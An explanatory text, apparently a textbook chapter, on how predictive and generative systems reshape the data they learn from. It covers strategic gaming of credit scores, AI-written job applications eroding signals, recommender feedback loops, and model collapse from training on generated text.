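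Gaming causes concept shift, whereas improvement may cause only covariate shift. Suppose that in a lender's old records, each additional $1,000 of card debt goes with a default risk 2 percentage points higher. An applicant who hides $1,000 of card debt by borrowing from a relative to pay it off looks safer but is no less likely to default. An applicant who pays off $1,000 by spending less may be safer, but the risk falls by the full 2 points only if the debt caused all of the difference. If people in debt also tend to have unstable jobs, which add to their risk, paying off $1,000 may lower the risk by less than 2 points.

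The lender cannot distinguish these applicants by their reported debts, so it has to wait and see whether people with newly low debts default as rarely as people with low debts used to. Some designers avoid the problem by using only features they believe cause the outcome, so that any response is welcome. This can sacrifice useful correlations, and Björkegren and colleagues object that people can manipulate most behaviour with some effort or expense.

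Gaming in this technical sense need not be dishonest. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of an online platform that wrongly censors an inoffensive post. The user can reword the post to get it past the filter. This changes only the feature, since the post was already inoffensive, but the platform now makes the right decision.

### Phone users in Nairobi

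Some lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues tested how people adapt to this kind of screening, using an app that 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash instead.

They first measured how easily people could change each behaviour, by paying randomly chosen participants for one behaviour at a time. For every US cent offered per text message, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. The same incentive for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. Participants at the 90th percentile of ability to adapt found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, and such differences are what weaken a feature.

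Participants then received challenges such as earning up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers compared two scoring rules. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text, because high earners had made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule also used the measurements of how hard each behavior was to change. It kept most of the weight on calls but deducted only 0.11 cents per text, because people can easily change how many texts they send. The researchers randomly assigned which rule applied and whether participants saw its formula.

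The table shows each rule's typical error (the root mean squared error) across challenges based on income, intelligence-test scores and overall phone activity.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing participants the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The robust rule's error with its formula shown was only 8% higher than the standard rule's with its formula hidden, and the researchers treat this 8% as an upper limit on how much transparency increases error. But it compares two different rules, and the robust rule's own error rose by 13% when participants saw its formula.

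The robust rule that Björkegren and colleagues call "stable" corresponds to the performative optimum rather than to a performatively stable model, because it minimises error on the data it is expected to produce. In one of their simulations, repeated retraining was a poor substitute for this rule because a rule refitted to only the latest responses kept alternating between high and low weights on the feature that was easiest to change.

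The experiment is good evidence that disclosing a rule can make it less accurate, but the effect may be a different size in real lending. In the baseline data, phone use accounted for only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, so there was little correlation to lose. Participants who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than usual, as the rule encouraged, but neither change was statistically significant.

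Few lenders could run an experiment like this to measure costs. As an alternative, the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by these predictions had a 0.75 correlation with the experimental estimates but were too low on average.

### When a costly signal becomes cheap

A generative model can break a correlation without scoring anyone, by producing the feature for people. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains why. Suppose an employer cannot observe applicants' ability, and a tailored cover letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by $10. A capable applicant understands the job quickly and spends $6 worth of time on the letter, while a less capable one would need $14 worth. Only capable applicants therefore write tailored letters, and employers are right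 to prefer applicants who do.

If a writing tool reduces the cost of a tailored letter to $1 for everyone, all applicants send one. Employers can no longer use the letters to identify capable applicants, so they have no reason to offer higher pay to applicants who send them.

In the lending example, equal costs left the correlation intact because the original feature contained the information. Here the information comes from differences in cost, as in the last row of the table about who can change a feature, so a tool that makes costs equal destroys that information.

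The loss matters most to employers who have little other information about applicants. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, economist Anaïs Galdin explains that employers on Freelancer.com, a platform for short-term remote work, receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a given job. Employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed 5.5 million applications to about 107,000 jobs from the eight months around the tool's launch. They measured how tailored each letter was by how much its keywords overlapped with those in the job description.

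The estimates for individual workers come from comparing those with and without access to the tool, before and after the launch. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations and the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. The callback estimate is imprecise, and the effect faded after two months. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most, and the best writers gained 27% less than they did.

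After the tool launched, tailoring became a weaker predictor of who would succeed. A given increase in tailoring was associated with a 51% smaller increase in the chance of a callback than before, and a 79% smaller increase in the chance of an offer. Cui and colleagues call these falls in correlation, but the figures are changes in regression coefficients. The tool produced only 17% of letters after its launch, but employers could not tell which ones, so they had reason to discount every tailored letter.

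This market-wide comparison has no control group. OpenAI released GPT-4, which can also write cover letters, a month before the platform's tool appeared. Cui and colleagues got similar results when they accounted for that release, but the tool may still not have caused the whole decline.

Their theoretical model assumes that AI improves every letter it helps with by the same amount. Letters then lose information because employers don't know who had help, and they would regain it if everyone used the tool, just as equal costs preserved the ranking of loan applicants. But the finding that weaker writers gained more suggests that the improvement is unequal. If the tool brings all letters closer to one standard, letters would still hide some of the differences between workers when everyone uses it.

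*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on the same platform over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade applications on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details of the job post. Before the release of ChatGPT, a grade one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of winning the job as much as asking for $26 less, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250.

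In jobs posted from late March 2024 onwards, the same advantage was worth $15, a fall of 42%. Galdin and Silbert's summary, that employers were willing to pay for customised applications before language models arrived but not afterwards, overstates their own estimate. Because grades became more spread out, the fall per point of the grade, 65%, is the better comparison with the 51% in Cui and colleagues' study.

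Galdin and Silbert also examined why tailored applications had been useful. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application (the average was about a minute and a half) got higher grades, and hired workers with higher grades were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, grades no longer predicted ratings. Among applications written with the platform's tool, those that took longer got lower grades. Time spent still predicted a good rating, but employers cannot see how long a worker spent. Ratings exist only for hired workers, so this evidence has a selective labels problem.

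To estimate how hiring would change if letters carried no information, Galdin and Silbert built an economic model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without letters. They used the model to infer workers' ability from their bids and effort. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Since real applications kept some of their value, these results are best read as an extreme case, not as changes observed on the platform.

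Two other works support the idea that AI makes applications less informative, but they disagree with Cui and colleagues about some of the consequences. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue that AI complicates screening by making impressive signals easier to produce. According to Cui and colleagues, an earlier version reported an experiment in which AI made employers and investors less accurate at screening applicants and startup pitches, even though the researchers had told employers which applicants had used it.

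*Labor market signals* (2026), a study from Tilburg University, reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, particularly those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvements were in standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. On Freelancer.com, however, an AI writing tool did bring more callbacks, at least for two months. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may then have learned to recognise AI-written letters.

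### Scientific papers and admissions essays

Polished writing has also served as a rough sign of good research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers that a language model had probably helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a sign of quality.

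More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without detected AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. This comparison uses only preprints posted since the start of 2023, far fewer than 2.1 million papers, and the most recent ones had little time to reach publication. The pattern remained after Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month of posting and the field.

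They also found this pattern in 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores instead of publication as the outcome. Complex writing went with better scores in papers without detected AI help and with worse scores in AI-assisted ones. These data include rejected papers and do not depend on how long publication takes.

The signalling argument explains why complex writing would lose its value, but not why it would become a bad sign. Highly complex prose in an AI-assisted paper may show that the authors left the model's text largely unedited, which would fit Galdin and Silbert's finding that quickly written AI applications got the highest grades. Flaws in detection could also contribute. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that their method almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so it may count careful AI users as unassisted. They also say they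 have not established causation, because researchers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

In university admissions, AI improved applicants' writing but not their chances of getting in. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The programme prohibited AI writing from 2023, but in the 2025 cycle 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classified as mainly AI-written. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the increase.

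Application essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. But in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. Adjusting for about 400 variables from the applications reduced it to 1.5 points. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised it to 2.6 points, or about 6 points for a typical AI user, who submitted more than two such essays. Unmeasured differences could still account for part of the remaining gap.

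The programme did not use detection software, but its admissions officers could partly recognise AI writing. In an experiment, they distinguished AI-written essays from human ones with an AUC of 0.70, and gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Their suspicions were often wrong, since the detector classified about a third of the suspected essays as not AI-written.

The study does not directly test whether essays became worse predictors of students' later performance. It does suggest why AI help had different effects on Freelancer.com and in admissions. An employer on Freelancer.com chooses quickly among dozens of letters and has no rule against AI, whereas an admissions officer reads five essays from each applicant under a rule that forbids it. Isley and colleagues left out 2025 admission decisions because the programme had seen their results and overhauled its process,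 so their study had changed the behaviour it was measuring.

### What replaces a lost signal

Employers on Freelancer.com appear to have started relying more on reputation, which AI cannot produce instantly. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's review score and callbacks grew 5% stronger after the tool's launch, while the link with offers did not change. The platform also lists applications in order of review score, so employers who stop reading letters may just contact the people at the top. Galdin and Silbert, whose later data begin almost a year after the tool's launch, found a larger shift. Employers had valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher as much as a $28 lower bid, and this rose to $46.

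In science, Kusumegi and colleagues predict that editors and reviewers may come to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, though they did not measure this. That shift would work against one of the main benefits they found. Researchers posted more papers after they began using AI, and the increase was especially large (43% to 89%, depending on the archive) for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are more likely to be writing in a second language. In the admissions study, international applicants' essays also improved the most, but these applicants used AI more than domestic applicants did, so a penalty for AI writing would affect them more often.

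Price is another possible substitute. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers who can no longer demonstrate their ability compete by bidding lower. Wages fall by 5%, and capable workers lose jobs because they tend to need higher pay. Employers are about as well off as before, because lower wages offset weaker hires. The observed data fit the simulation only partly. The average winning bid fell by about 5% between the two periods, but the lowest bidder won only 16% of awarded jobs, down from 24%. Neither change can be attributed solely to AI's effect on signalling, because applications per job also more than doubled.

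Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. These shares could stay the same even if different people were getting the jobs. Capable newcomers have the most to lose, because they cannot earn reviews until someone hires them, and a carefully written application used to be one way to persuade an employer. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, workers who had never won a job on the platform sent 21% of applications, up from 13%.

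## When recommendations shape the choices they learn from

On Freelancer.com, good reviews make workers easier to find, which helps them earn more reviews. Recommender systems, which select the videos, products or restaurants that people see, have a similar feedback loop. A model scores the available items for each user, and the app shows those with the highest scores. The app logs which ones the user clicks, and engineers retrain the model on the log. Since people can click only on what they see, each log partly reflects the previous model's ranking.

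### Position, data and taste

Suppose an app recommends two equally good videos, A and B. If either were at the top of the screen, 10% of viewers would click it, but people click less on lower positions. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates this decline by multiplying an item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is its position. An item in second place therefore has 57% of the appeal it would have in first place.

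By chance, A starts with 12 recorded clicks and B with 10, and the app puts the video with more clicks on top. With 1,000 viewers a day, A gains 100 clicks daily and B gains about 57. After ten days the log contains 1,012 clicks for A and 584 for B. As with the two police districts, a chance lead in the early records has grown, here from 2 clicks to 428.

The error can be harder to correct if the app can show only one video. Suppose A and B both have a true click rate of 10%, and the app shows each to 20 viewers. A gets three clicks and B gets one, which is not unusual, since a video with that rate gets one click or none in 39% of such trials. The app estimates rates of 15% and 5% and shows only A from then on. More data bring A's estimate down to 10%, but that is still above 5%, so the app never shows B again. The lender had the same problem because it never learned about the applicants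 it refused.

People's tastes may also change. Someone who has watched several episodes of a series may come to like it and click on it wherever it appears. Each row of the table shows how one factor alone (position, the amount of exposure or a change in taste) could produce the same click counts.

| Cause | Viewers shown A and B | Clicks on A and B | Clicks if the app swaps their positions and shows each to 1,000 viewers |
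|---|---|---|---|
| A has the better position | 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 and 57 | 57 and 100 |
| The app shows A more often | 1,000 and 574 | 100 and 57 | 100 and 100 |
| Viewers have come to prefer A | 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 and 57 | 100 and 57 |

A log that contains only clicks cannot distinguish these causes. Recording how often the app showed each video reveals unequal exposure, and swapping the videos' positions separates the effect of position from the effect of taste. (Researchers can use similar swaps to measure a platform's power over its users.) If viewers still prefer A after the swap, they may have preferred it before they used the app, so the developers would also need to compare viewers who have seen A before with newcomers.

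### Growing alike without a change in taste

Much of the argument about retrained recommenders starts from two simulations. In one, Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who each chose one item per round, with ten new items added every round. They compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true preferences. They measured the similarity of two users by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen.

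When a method was trained only once, after 50 rounds, users with similar profiles became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. When it was retrained in every round after the tenth, these users kept growing more alike without getting more value from their choices. This happened with all four methods but not with random recommendations. Users who did worst relative to the ideal system also tended to have become most like their nearest neighbours. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of retraining, because the two schedules also differ in how much data the methods had before they were first trained.

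Since the simulated users' tastes never changed, their choices grew more similar entirely because of which items they saw and where those items were ranked. Although users knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, they would pick the tenth-ranked item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as good. Chaney and colleagues report that discounting lower positions differently gave the same results. Users also could not choose the same item twice.

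The study also identified a bias in tests that use old logs, which favour recommenders similar to the one that shaped the logs. For example, many researchers test their methods on public data from MovieLens, a site that recommends films by comparing users' behaviour. Methods that work the same way will probably do well on those data.

### Interests that grow by being fed

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the user clicks on the item with probability

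p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)).

A click changes μ by δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ, so each appearance of the item changes μ by δ(2p − 1) on average. Suppose δ is positive. If μ is above zero, the user clicks more than half the time and interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. If μ is below zero, interest tends to fall. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions of this kind, interest in an item that the system keeps showing eventually rises or falls without limit.

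They then simulated a system that showed one user five out of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. With every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. This happened faster when the system knew the user's interests exactly than with two systems that had to learn them by trial and error. Random selection also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, though new items did not stop the drift when the system knew the user's interests exactly.

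The outcome depends on the sign of δ. If a click reduced interest, as a meal reduces hunger, interest would tend to return to the middle. Interest also settles down in one version of the researchers' simpler linear model. Real people probably respond in both ways, depending on the item, but the study has no data on how often. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest can't be observed directly, so a practical test would need a proxy for it.

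Their model also covers only one user and treats items as unrelated. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, a standard method that uses some people's choices to predict what others will like.

### Restaurants in four American metropolitan areas

Unlike videos, restaurants have limited room and customers have to travel to them. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) simulated recommendations for food venues using GPS records from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They selected 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from four groups based on neighbourhood income.

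The simulated residents keep their recorded schedules, but an algorithm influences where they eat. It recommends up to 20 venues within a realistic distance that still have room, and the resident picks one, usually favouring those with higher scores. The algorithm retrains every week on the previous four months of visits. The simulation repeats six months of schedules to cover about three years, and a control run uses the same algorithm without retraining.

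To measure segregation, the researchers calculated how much of each person's exposure at venues was to each income group. If s₁ to s₄ are these four shares, the person's score is

S = ⅔(|s₁ − ¼| + |s₂ − ¼| + |s₃ − ¼| + |s₄ − ¼|).

A person who meets all groups equally scores 0, and one who meets only a single group scores 1. Someone whose exposure is 40% to one group and 20% to each of the other three scores 0.2. The table gives the Boston results. Accuracy is a standard score for how well an algorithm ranks the venues people later visited. A venue counts as unvisited if no simulated resident has been there for three months.

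| What the algorithm ranks by | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Unvisited without retraining | Unvisited with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| Similar venues | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| Similar people's visits | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Where everyone goes next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |
| No algorithm (recorded visits) | – | 0.291 | – | – |

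With each of these four algorithms, at least a fifth of venues lost all their simulated visitors in every metropolitan area. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss. In the first row, for instance, it added 30.7 percentage points to the unvisited share, or 67% of the final 45.8%. A neural network tested only in Boston left slightly fewer venues unvisited, at 17.8%. Venues in less active neighbourhoods were the most likely to lose their visitors.

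The most accurate algorithm left people 15% to 21% more segregated than they were in the recorded visits. People often return to familiar places, so an algorithm that recommends those places predicts past behaviour well but keeps them among the same people. The two algorithms that relied most on other people's visits reduced segregation by sending people from different groups to the same venues, which left many other venues empty.

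In all four areas, the more accurate the algorithm, the higher the segregation. Four algorithms are too few to establish a general law, and the trade-off is sometimes small. Switching from an algorithm based on a person's own visits to one based on similar venues lowers accuracy by only 4% to 5%, and it also reduces segregation and the number of unvisited venues.

Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that works with a platform's existing algorithm. It scales the algorithm's scores to run from 0 to 1, gives each venue a second score that is higher if fewer people have visited it recently, and combines them:

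new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × score for being little visited.

Suppose a popular restaurant scores 1 and 0, and a quiet one scores 0.4 and 1. The popular restaurant still ranks first at λ = 0.3, with 0.70 against 0.58, but the quiet one ranks first at λ = 0.5, with 0.70 against 0.50.

In Boston, the researchers used the largest λ they had tested that reduced accuracy by no more than 15%. The number of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% with three algorithms and rose by 1% with the fourth. A more personalised remedy, which matched recommendations to each person's past share of less popular venues, had little effect because that share was already small. A platform that judged remedies only by their accuracy on old visits would reject the first one because it lowers that accuracy.

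The mobility data make the schedules and distances realistic, but the researchers had to assume how people respond to recommendations. In the main runs, residents follow a recommendation on every food trip. The algorithm also stops recommending venues that have had no visits for four months, so a venue that drops out cannot regain visitors. In a real city, people also find restaurants by walking past them or hearing about them from friends. When the researchers let residents ignore some recommendations in Boston, fewer venues lost their visitors, but the algorithms' ranking by segregation stayed the same.

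A venue that gets no visits in the simulation would also not necessarily close in reality, because the simulated residents are only a sample of its customers. The results are therefore better evidence of how algorithms compare than of how many restaurants a real app would leave without customers. Weng and colleagues suggest running such comparisons before deployment and connect their method to the risk assessments that European law requires of very large platforms.

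### Experiments with real feeds

Several experiments on social media have changed what people saw without detectably changing their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

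Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Making the recommendations more partisan changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

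One study of YouTube did not find the expected increase in exposure to radical content. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes one of the study's researchers as saying that people who followed recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. In contrast, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement increased consumption of ideologically extreme content and divided audiences more sharply.

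In two field experiments, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). One group saw 91% fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party than its control group, and felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Another group saw 23% more such posts and felt 2.5 degrees colder.

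*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 participants. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. They did not significantly change well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

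The best evidence of a loop comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but did not change party allegiance or hostility between parties. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect on their views.

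The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Among users who shared their account names, 11.7% followed conservative accounts after seven weeks with the algorithm on, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these choices keep affecting what people see after the algorithm is off. In a smaller sample, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed in unmeasured ways.

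### Short experiments and long simulations

If a feed has lasting effects on people's views, an experiment that switches it off after years of use may find no effect even though the feed once changed those views. The null result on Facebook and Instagram is therefore weaker evidence against such an effect than it seems, although those platforms may also differ from X.

Gradual changes in taste are also easy to miss. Suppose interest in an item starts at 0.5 in Jiang and colleagues' model and moves by 0.01 each time the item appears. If interest follows its average path, the chance of a click rises from 62% to only 63% after 20 appearances, but to about 98% after 500. Liu and colleagues could not have detected such a slow change in 23-minute sessions.

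Six months is long enough for many individual reactions, and Stray and colleagues think they probably measured settled effects. But their participants were a tiny share of each platform's users, so nearly all the clicks that trained the platforms' models still came from other people, and creators had no reason to write for the experimental rankings. They expect the effects would be larger if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, but they could not test this with their design.

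*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead estimated what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. In its estimates, the political debate became consistently less segregated, though the effect was visible only across the whole network. Experiments on individuals may be missing this effect, but no platform has made the change, so it remains an estimate.

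Simulations can cover whole populations for years, but their rules may already build in the feedback loop. If every click increases interest, or an unvisited restaurant can never return, choices will narrow to some extent whatever data the researchers use. Field evidence does not always agree with the simulations' results. Weng and colleagues note that in several simulations each user's choices became more varied while the population's choices became less varied. A randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse.

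## When generative models learn from a world they have written

The recommenders in the previous section choose among existing videos and restaurants. A generative model produces new text or images, and people publish some of them online. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, so a later model may learn from an earlier model's output.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so the preceding text is the feature and the next token is the outcome. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Once someone publishes the result, the model's predictions become part of the record of which words follow which.

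### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 100 sentences mention a fizzy drink, and 90 call it "soda", 9 call it "pop" and 1 calls it "tonic", an old Boston word. A model learns these frequencies exactly and writes 100 new sentences, choosing the word in each at random with the learned frequencies as probabilities. A second model learns from the new sentences alone and writes another 100, and so on.

The chance that none of the first 100 new sentences contains "tonic" is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. The word has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. If only Bostonians used it, its loss also removes a correlation between city and vocabulary.

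No model in this chain favours the common words. The expected share of "tonic" stays at 1% in every round, because the word occasionally spreads instead of dying out. It is variety that shrinks. Let V be the chance that two sentences drawn at random use different words. Two draws from a set of M sentences land on the same sentence with probability 1/M, and otherwise they amount to two independent draws from the model that wrote the set. On average, therefore,

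Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/M)Vₜ.

With M = 100, variety halves in about 69 rounds and eventually reaches zero, when every sentence uses the same word. There is a 90% chance that this word is "soda" and a 1% chance that it is "tonic". A larger sample slows the loss and shifts it to rarer cases. In a sample of a million sentences, "tonic" would survive for a very long time, but a phrase that occurs once in a million sentences would still have a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

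### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, brought wide attention to this problem, which they call model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output varies little and barely resembles the original data. The drinks example includes only the error from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may miss the best fit even with unlimited data.

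They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens, the model generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, had it generate another, and so on.

The researchers tested every generation on real text and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Training on the real text had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations that saw none of the original text did 20 to 28 points worse. That was still far better than the model had done before any training on the real text, so "collapse" is a strong word for this result. But the later generations' output did become odd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about something that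 had been translated into more than 100 languages.

In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance got only slightly worse.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

The outcome depends mainly on whether new data replace the old. In the theory Shumailov and colleagues present, each generation learns only from the output of the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it.

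In the drinks example, the original "tonic" sentence would then stay in the pool forever. The pool would behave like the urn that Ensign and colleagues used to model police patrols, where shares settle at a level that depends partly on luck. When added, the second batch makes up half of the pool, the third a third, and the i-th 1/i. The i-th batch's random errors therefore move the overall shares 1/i as much as they would if that batch were the whole pool, and the variety lost is 1/i² as large. Since the sum of 1/i² is finite, the total expected loss is bounded. In this example it stays below 1% over any number of rounds, whereas all the variety would eventually be lost if new data replaced old.

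Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a sequence of linear regressions, each of which fits a straight-line relationship to outcomes that earlier models generated. The table gives the error on real data as a multiple of the first model's.

| Number of models so far | Train on the latest batch only | Train on the latest model's output only, in growing amounts | Train on all data so far |
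|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last column never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the middle column, where the training sets are equally large but contain only generated data, the error grows more slowly but still without limit. The larger training set therefore can't by itself explain why accumulation works.

The experiments mostly agree with the theorem. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories (which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "real" data were synthetic). The error rose for every model and setting when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. With accumulated data, the error also held steady for a model of molecular structures. For pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise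 in error without stopping it, and later faces lost details such as glasses.

A bounded error can still be unnecessarily large. In the theorem, it ends up 64% above that of the first model, which learned from real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same objection, citing earlier work in which the final model performed worse after large amounts of synthetic data had accumulated than a model trained only on real data.

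### Mixing in real data

Developers can also limit how much generated data they use. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) studied models that train in every round on the original real data plus the latest model's output. They proved that this process is stable if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and real data make up enough of the mixture. When they trained models on photographs of faces, an equal mix of real and generated data produced images about as good as those from real data alone, while retraining only on generated data made the images visibly worse.

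Hardt instead considers fresh human text, which plays the part of the stable signal. He assumes unlimited data, so that each model reproduces the distribution of its training set exactly. Let P* be the distribution of human text, Pₜ that of the current model, and λ the share of the next training set that the current model writes. Then

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*).

The model's error still shrinks to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds if only 10% of each training set is fresh human text (λ = 0.9), but it doesn't shrink at all without fresh text. That result is compatible with the loss of "tonic", because rare words disappear through finite sampling, which Hardt's assumption excludes.

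The error still tends to zero if the human share shrinks every round, as long as the shares over all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains forever.

In this model, keeping all past data protects rare words from disappearing by chance, but it also preserves the mistakes of early models, so the error falls more slowly. Suppose that half of the new text in each round is human. A developer who discards old data reduces the error to less than a tenth of its initial size in four rounds. If the developer keeps everything, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, and a similar reduction takes about 100 rounds.

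### How much of the web is generated

In practice, developers come closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Hardt notes that they rarely discard data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three versions. It is still unclear how much of the new data was written by people.

The most thorough estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages dating from January 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. It ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for false alarms and missed cases. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025,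 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

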